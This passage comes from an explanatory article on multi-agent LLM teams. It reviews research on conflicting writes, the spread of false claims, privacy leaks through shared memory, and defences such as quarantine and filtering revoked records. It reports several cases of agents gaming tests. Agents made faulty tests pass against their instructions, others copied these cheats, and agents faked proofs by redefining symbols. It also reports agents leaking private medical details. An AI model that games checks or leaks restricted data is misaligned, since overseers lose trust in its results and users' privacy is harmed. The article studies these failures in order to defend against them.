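For example, if Flights and Hotels saved the €800 flight and the €850 room in separate files and neither agent read the other's, both writes would pass, even though together they broke the €1,500 limit. They would pass because the limit, which both agents had read, hadn't changed.

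Code has many conflicts like this:

- An engineer looks for a function that formats prices, finds none and writes one. Meanwhile a colleague adds another in a new file. Nothing the first engineer read has changed, but the project now has two functions that may round differently.
- Two engineers read the same vague specification and interpret it differently. One stores dates as text and the other as numbers, in files that neither has reason to open until somebody connects them.
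- An engineer receives a rejection, reads the new version and misunderstands it. Its next edit passes because its version numbers are up to date.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this in STORM's failures. In nearly all the failed runs, STORM had accepted edits to the same file from different tasks, as well as edits to files that a task wasn't supposed to cover. Every edit had passed the version check.

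A check can also miss a read that the program didn't record. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, which uses agents' network requests to work out what they have read, couldn't detect 74% of reads in one set of programming tasks. An agent may have read a file many steps earlier or relied on messages from teammates, as Budget did with its €760 total.

The best protection against these conflicts is to test the combined result. For the travel team, code can add up the saved prices and block the payment if the total exceeds the limit. It should lock both files while it does this, which takes milliseconds because no model is involved. For software, the team can run all the tests after each accepted edit, including tests that use several engineers' code together. Tests catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for. Cognition's rule of having a single agent do the writing is still safer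 where incompatible choices are likely and hard to test, such as in the visual style of a game.

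## Do errors, cheating and private data spread along the same routes?

Once Hotels is on Flights' listener list, it receives a new arrival day in time. It also receives everything else Flights writes, including wrong prices and perhaps the user's passport number.

Leaving Hotels off the list doesn't keep the passport number from it either. If Flights includes the number in its first message, Budget and the Planner can still pass it on to Hotels. In the earlier example, that path delivered the arrival day only 81% of the time, which was too unreliable, but an 81% chance of leaking a passport number is far too high.

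### How many connections can a team afford?

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, express this conflict as a pair of limits. In their model, each agent forms an answer, hears the answers of $k$ neighbours and goes with the majority. Let $k_\star$ be the smallest number of neighbours that makes the majority accurate enough. A false claim tends to die out early if each agent that holds it passes it on to fewer than one other agent on average. That average is $q\tau k$, where $\tau$ is the expected exposure through one connection before the sender is corrected, and $q$ is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, both conditions hold when

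$$k_\star \le k < \frac{1}{q\tau}.$$

In one example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and reaching 90% accuracy takes 16 neighbours per agent. With $\tau = 0.12$ and $q = 1/3$, each agent can have up to 24 neighbours before false claims start to multiply. If $q$ is 2/3, the limit falls to 12, which is fewer than the 16 needed for accuracy. No graph then meets both conditions, and the developer has to make the agents harder to convince.

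The model assumes that agents make independent mistakes, which is optimistic when they all run on the same LLM. It also assumes that each new connection adds exposure. If agents instead divide a fixed amount of communication among their neighbours, extra connections don't make it easier for a claim to spread widely. Broadcast is closer to the model's assumption about exposure, because every recipient gets the whole message.

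Niu and colleagues also planted false claims among six Grok 4.3 agents. A third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim whether agents had two, four or five neighbours, so the average number of immediate adopters rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and then 1.67. The agents were following reliability scores in their prompts, and two of the six scores were low enough to make an agent adopt the claim. The test therefore confirms that a fixed adoption rate produces more adopters when agents have more neighbours, but it doesn't measure how readily agents believe false claims in ordinary work.

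### Cheating that passes between teammates

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer for that one input. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

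When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a file containing their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teammates weren't the only cause of the cheating. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they got the same sentence.

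Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from using it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. A rejected cheat still contains a working method for passing the test, so a team that keeps rejected work in a shared file also shows other agents how to cheat.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is good evidence that cheating spreads from agents to those who see their code.

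Vaid's experiment is weaker evidence about how much one arrow adds to cheating. Apart from the planted agent, Vaid didn't choose which agents would have cheating neighbours, and those agents may have differed in other ways. For example, in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test was enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%. The smaller experiments, which changed only the contents of the file, are better evidence that exposure causes cheating.

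The experiment also provides little evidence about which network structure is safest. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours were also connected to each other, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of that size. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

All of Vaid's experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

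In a research project described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses cheating that spread through a message board, but cautions that agents may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

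#### Warnings use the same routes

Isolating agents from their teammates would also block warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 when an honest teammate warned them in the team chat, and to 2 with two warnings.

The timing of warnings also mattered. After the automatic check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A team should therefore give warnings before it accepts the work, and use hidden tests to decide what to accept.

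### False claims on different graphs

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, put one agent that promoted an invented claim in a group with five honest agents. The 540 claims covered subjects from shopping to mathematics and ranged from plausible to impossible. Yu and colleagues arranged the agents in three ways and counted how many honest agents accepted the claim after ten rounds:

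| Model | Asked alone | All connected | Tree | Two communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 50.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 38.9% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

For most models, the graph made little difference to how far a claim spread, probably because the agents could also all search a common store of web pages. The promoter published supporting articles there every round, and agents that accepted the claim added their own. The travel team would have the same weakness if it combined careful listener lists with a trip file that everyone reads.

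The graph mattered much more in *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which planted single errors in existing frameworks. In LangGraph and CrewAI teams with a supervisor in the middle, an error planted in the supervisor had an infection rate of 100%. When the error started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the error could spread only if the supervisor adopted it. In the travel team, the Planner's messages are therefore the most worth checking.

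Xie and colleagues also put an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent ended up relying on it. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. But reviewer roles didn't reliably stop the error.

Sending the correct fact along the same routes may not be enough to correct an error. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), 83% of agents that held only the true evidence also acquired the false evidence by the next round, while only 38% of those that held only the false evidence acquired the true evidence. Fewer than 45% of the agents that held both voted for the truth. The false testimony came from the agent with the key role in the task, which probably made it more convincing.

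### Private information in PiSAs

A passport number is correct, and Flights needs it to book a ticket. It causes harm only when it reaches the wrong agent or user. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested how well agents handle such information in 265 workplace scenarios, where several users share one system. They measured two kinds of violation:

- An appropriateness violation occurs when information that shouldn't affect the task turns up in the facts gathered for it or in messages between agents.
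- A visibility violation occurs when information reaches a user who shouldn't have it, for instance through a store that the user's agent can read.

In one scenario, a system has to schedule meetings around an employee, Eli, who is away on Tuesday morning for cancer treatment. The scheduler needs to know when Eli is away, but not why. A single agent with access to everything listed the treatment among its gathered facts, then wrote a schedule that mentioned only "unavailability conflicts". Someone who checked only the schedule would have missed the violation. When each user had a separate agent, Eli's agent disclosed less, but still told the coordinator that Eli had a medical appointment.

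Gupta and colleagues then compared four kinds of memory in a team with a central coordinator. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with strong instructions to protect privacy:

| Memory | Messages per run | Needed facts gathered | Appropriateness violations | Visibility violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 58.9% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Private | 12.3 | 54.3% | 13.7% | 10.1% |
| Shared | 5.7 | 66.4% | 12.4% | 34.8% |
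| Hybrid (private and shared) | 6.1 | 65.5% | 11.8% | 36.5% |

Shared memory helped the agents find what they needed with fewer than half as many messages, but it tripled visibility violations. Giving each agent a private store as well didn't help, because the agents still wrote restricted information to the shared one. The results were similar in a team without a coordinator.

Private memory alone mostly moved the leaks from the agents' contexts to their private stores. Violations in the contexts fell from 11.0% to 0.8%, but 9.4% of the restricted items ended up in the private store of an agent whose user shouldn't have had them.

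These rates use a deliberately strict definition of a leak. An item counts as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, and an item in the shared store counts even if nobody reads it. The shared store had no access rules, so the results don't show that a store with good rules would leak as much.

The agents rarely shared details that were plainly irrelevant. In a single-agent test, the same model leaked 0.2% of unrelated personal facts, 35.7% of private details attached to useful facts, and 42.9% of facts that only looked relevant. The detail about Eli's treatment could leak because it is in the same sentence as the time of the absence.

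### Access rules, source labels and quarantine

An access rule on each record is the obvious defence for private data, but it only works if the service enforces it, and the service behind *Governed Shared Memory* didn't always do so. The rule also doesn't cover messages based on the record. Once Flights has read the passport number with permission, the rule doesn't stop it from repeating the number to Budget.

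A program could extend the rule by giving every new message the audience that all its sources have in common. If message $m$ draws on records $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and $A$ is the set of agents allowed to read something, then

$$A(m) = A(r_1) \cap A(r_2) \cap \dots \cap A(r_n).$$

This is safe, but it also blocks harmless messages. If Flights reads the trip dates, which all four agents may see, and the passport number, which only Flights may see, it can't send its next message to anyone, so Budget doesn't get the fare.

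Separating the private detail from the useful one in advance works better. Gupta and colleagues found that, on a set of job-assignment tasks, supplying a version without the private detail cut appropriateness violations from 18.0% to 4.9%, while marking the detail as sensitive cut them only to 16.5%. For the passport number, the developer can go further and keep it out of every context, including that of Flights, because the booking tool can read it from the program's stored data.

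Access rules don't stop errors or cheating, since the Hotels agent is allowed to read the dates whether they are right or wrong. Source labels make errors traceable, but they don't seem to make agents much more careful. When Yu and colleagues labelled the original web pages as official, acceptance of false claims fell from 84.4% to 83.4%. In Vaid's study, a note that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

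Quarantine relies less on the recipient's judgement. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and returns them to the sender with an explanation. Depending on the setting, it checks the remaining claims or passes them on marked as unverified. They tested it against planted errors, some of them disguised as company policy or urgent security warnings:

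| Defence | Usable results without the error | Tokens per such result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Block contradictions, mark the rest as unverified | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Also check unverified claims from central agents | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Check all unverified claims | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The least resource-intensive form of quarantine provides most of the benefit. Blocking messages is essential, because when the researchers kept the checks but let the messages through, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without any defence. The checks could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, which many teams won't have.

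Quarantine can also hold up changes that the team needs. If the program has confirmed 12 May and Flights reports that the user now wants 19 May, the program would block the new date because it contradicts a confirmed claim. The program therefore has to update the confirmed date from the user's own message before it checks what the agents write.

### Recalling what an agent has already read

When a bad record gets through, the team has to withdraw it. Even the step that should be easiest, stopping the store from returning the record, can fail. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. Two of them, Graphiti and a version of mem0 with one setting changed, marked the old policy as revoked but still returned it, ranked above the new one. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials, agents then took the action that the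 new policy prohibited.

Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because their contexts didn't show which policy was outdated. When the program filtered out revoked records before the agents saw them, no agent took the prohibited action. The filter adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Filtering messages doesn't remove text that an agent has already received. Halfway through a run, Yu and colleagues silenced the agent that was promoting a false claim, and acceptance among the other agents changed by less than a percentage point. Those agents still had their memories and the published articles. Adding articles that refuted the claim lowered acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%. Broadcasting a correction to every agent, the widest route available, worked best but still left acceptance at 27.8%.

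Private contexts make recall difficult. The program's delivery log records who received the original message, but not who received the same fact in different words. The program can find every agent that could have received the fact by running the path test for listener lists from the moment of the leak. For a passport number in Flights' first message, that includes all four agents by the time Hotels acts in round 2. The program would then have to search four contexts and any notes the agents had saved. As with Concord's repairs, deleting a false landing time from Hotels' context wouldn't cancel the room that Hotels booked because of it.

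The right repair also depends on what spread. A later message can correct a wrong date. Private data has to be deleted from the text, because a message asking Hotels to forget a passport number would leave the original in Hotels' context, and the message itself would have to avoid repeating the number. An agent that has read a working cheat can still use it after learning that the team rejected it.

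Restarting the affected agents is the most thorough option. The program can restore each one to a point before the leak and resend only the messages it should have had. Starting a new agent from the old one's notes takes less work. Vaid tested this with agents that had seen an accepted cheat. On a new problem, 70% of those that continued in the same conversation cheated, compared with 39% of new agents given only the notes. The second figure is close to the 32% among agents whose earlier problem had come with an empty file. A clean context has a similar advantage in code review. But the notes can contain a passport number or a wrong date, so the program has to check them before giving them to the new agent.

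Developers have little research to guide them here. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers have concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. The rarest capability it found was rollback, the ability to undo a bad record and its effects. Until rollback is more common, the travel team should not share information it can't take back, such as a passport number, before the program has checked both the content and the recipient.
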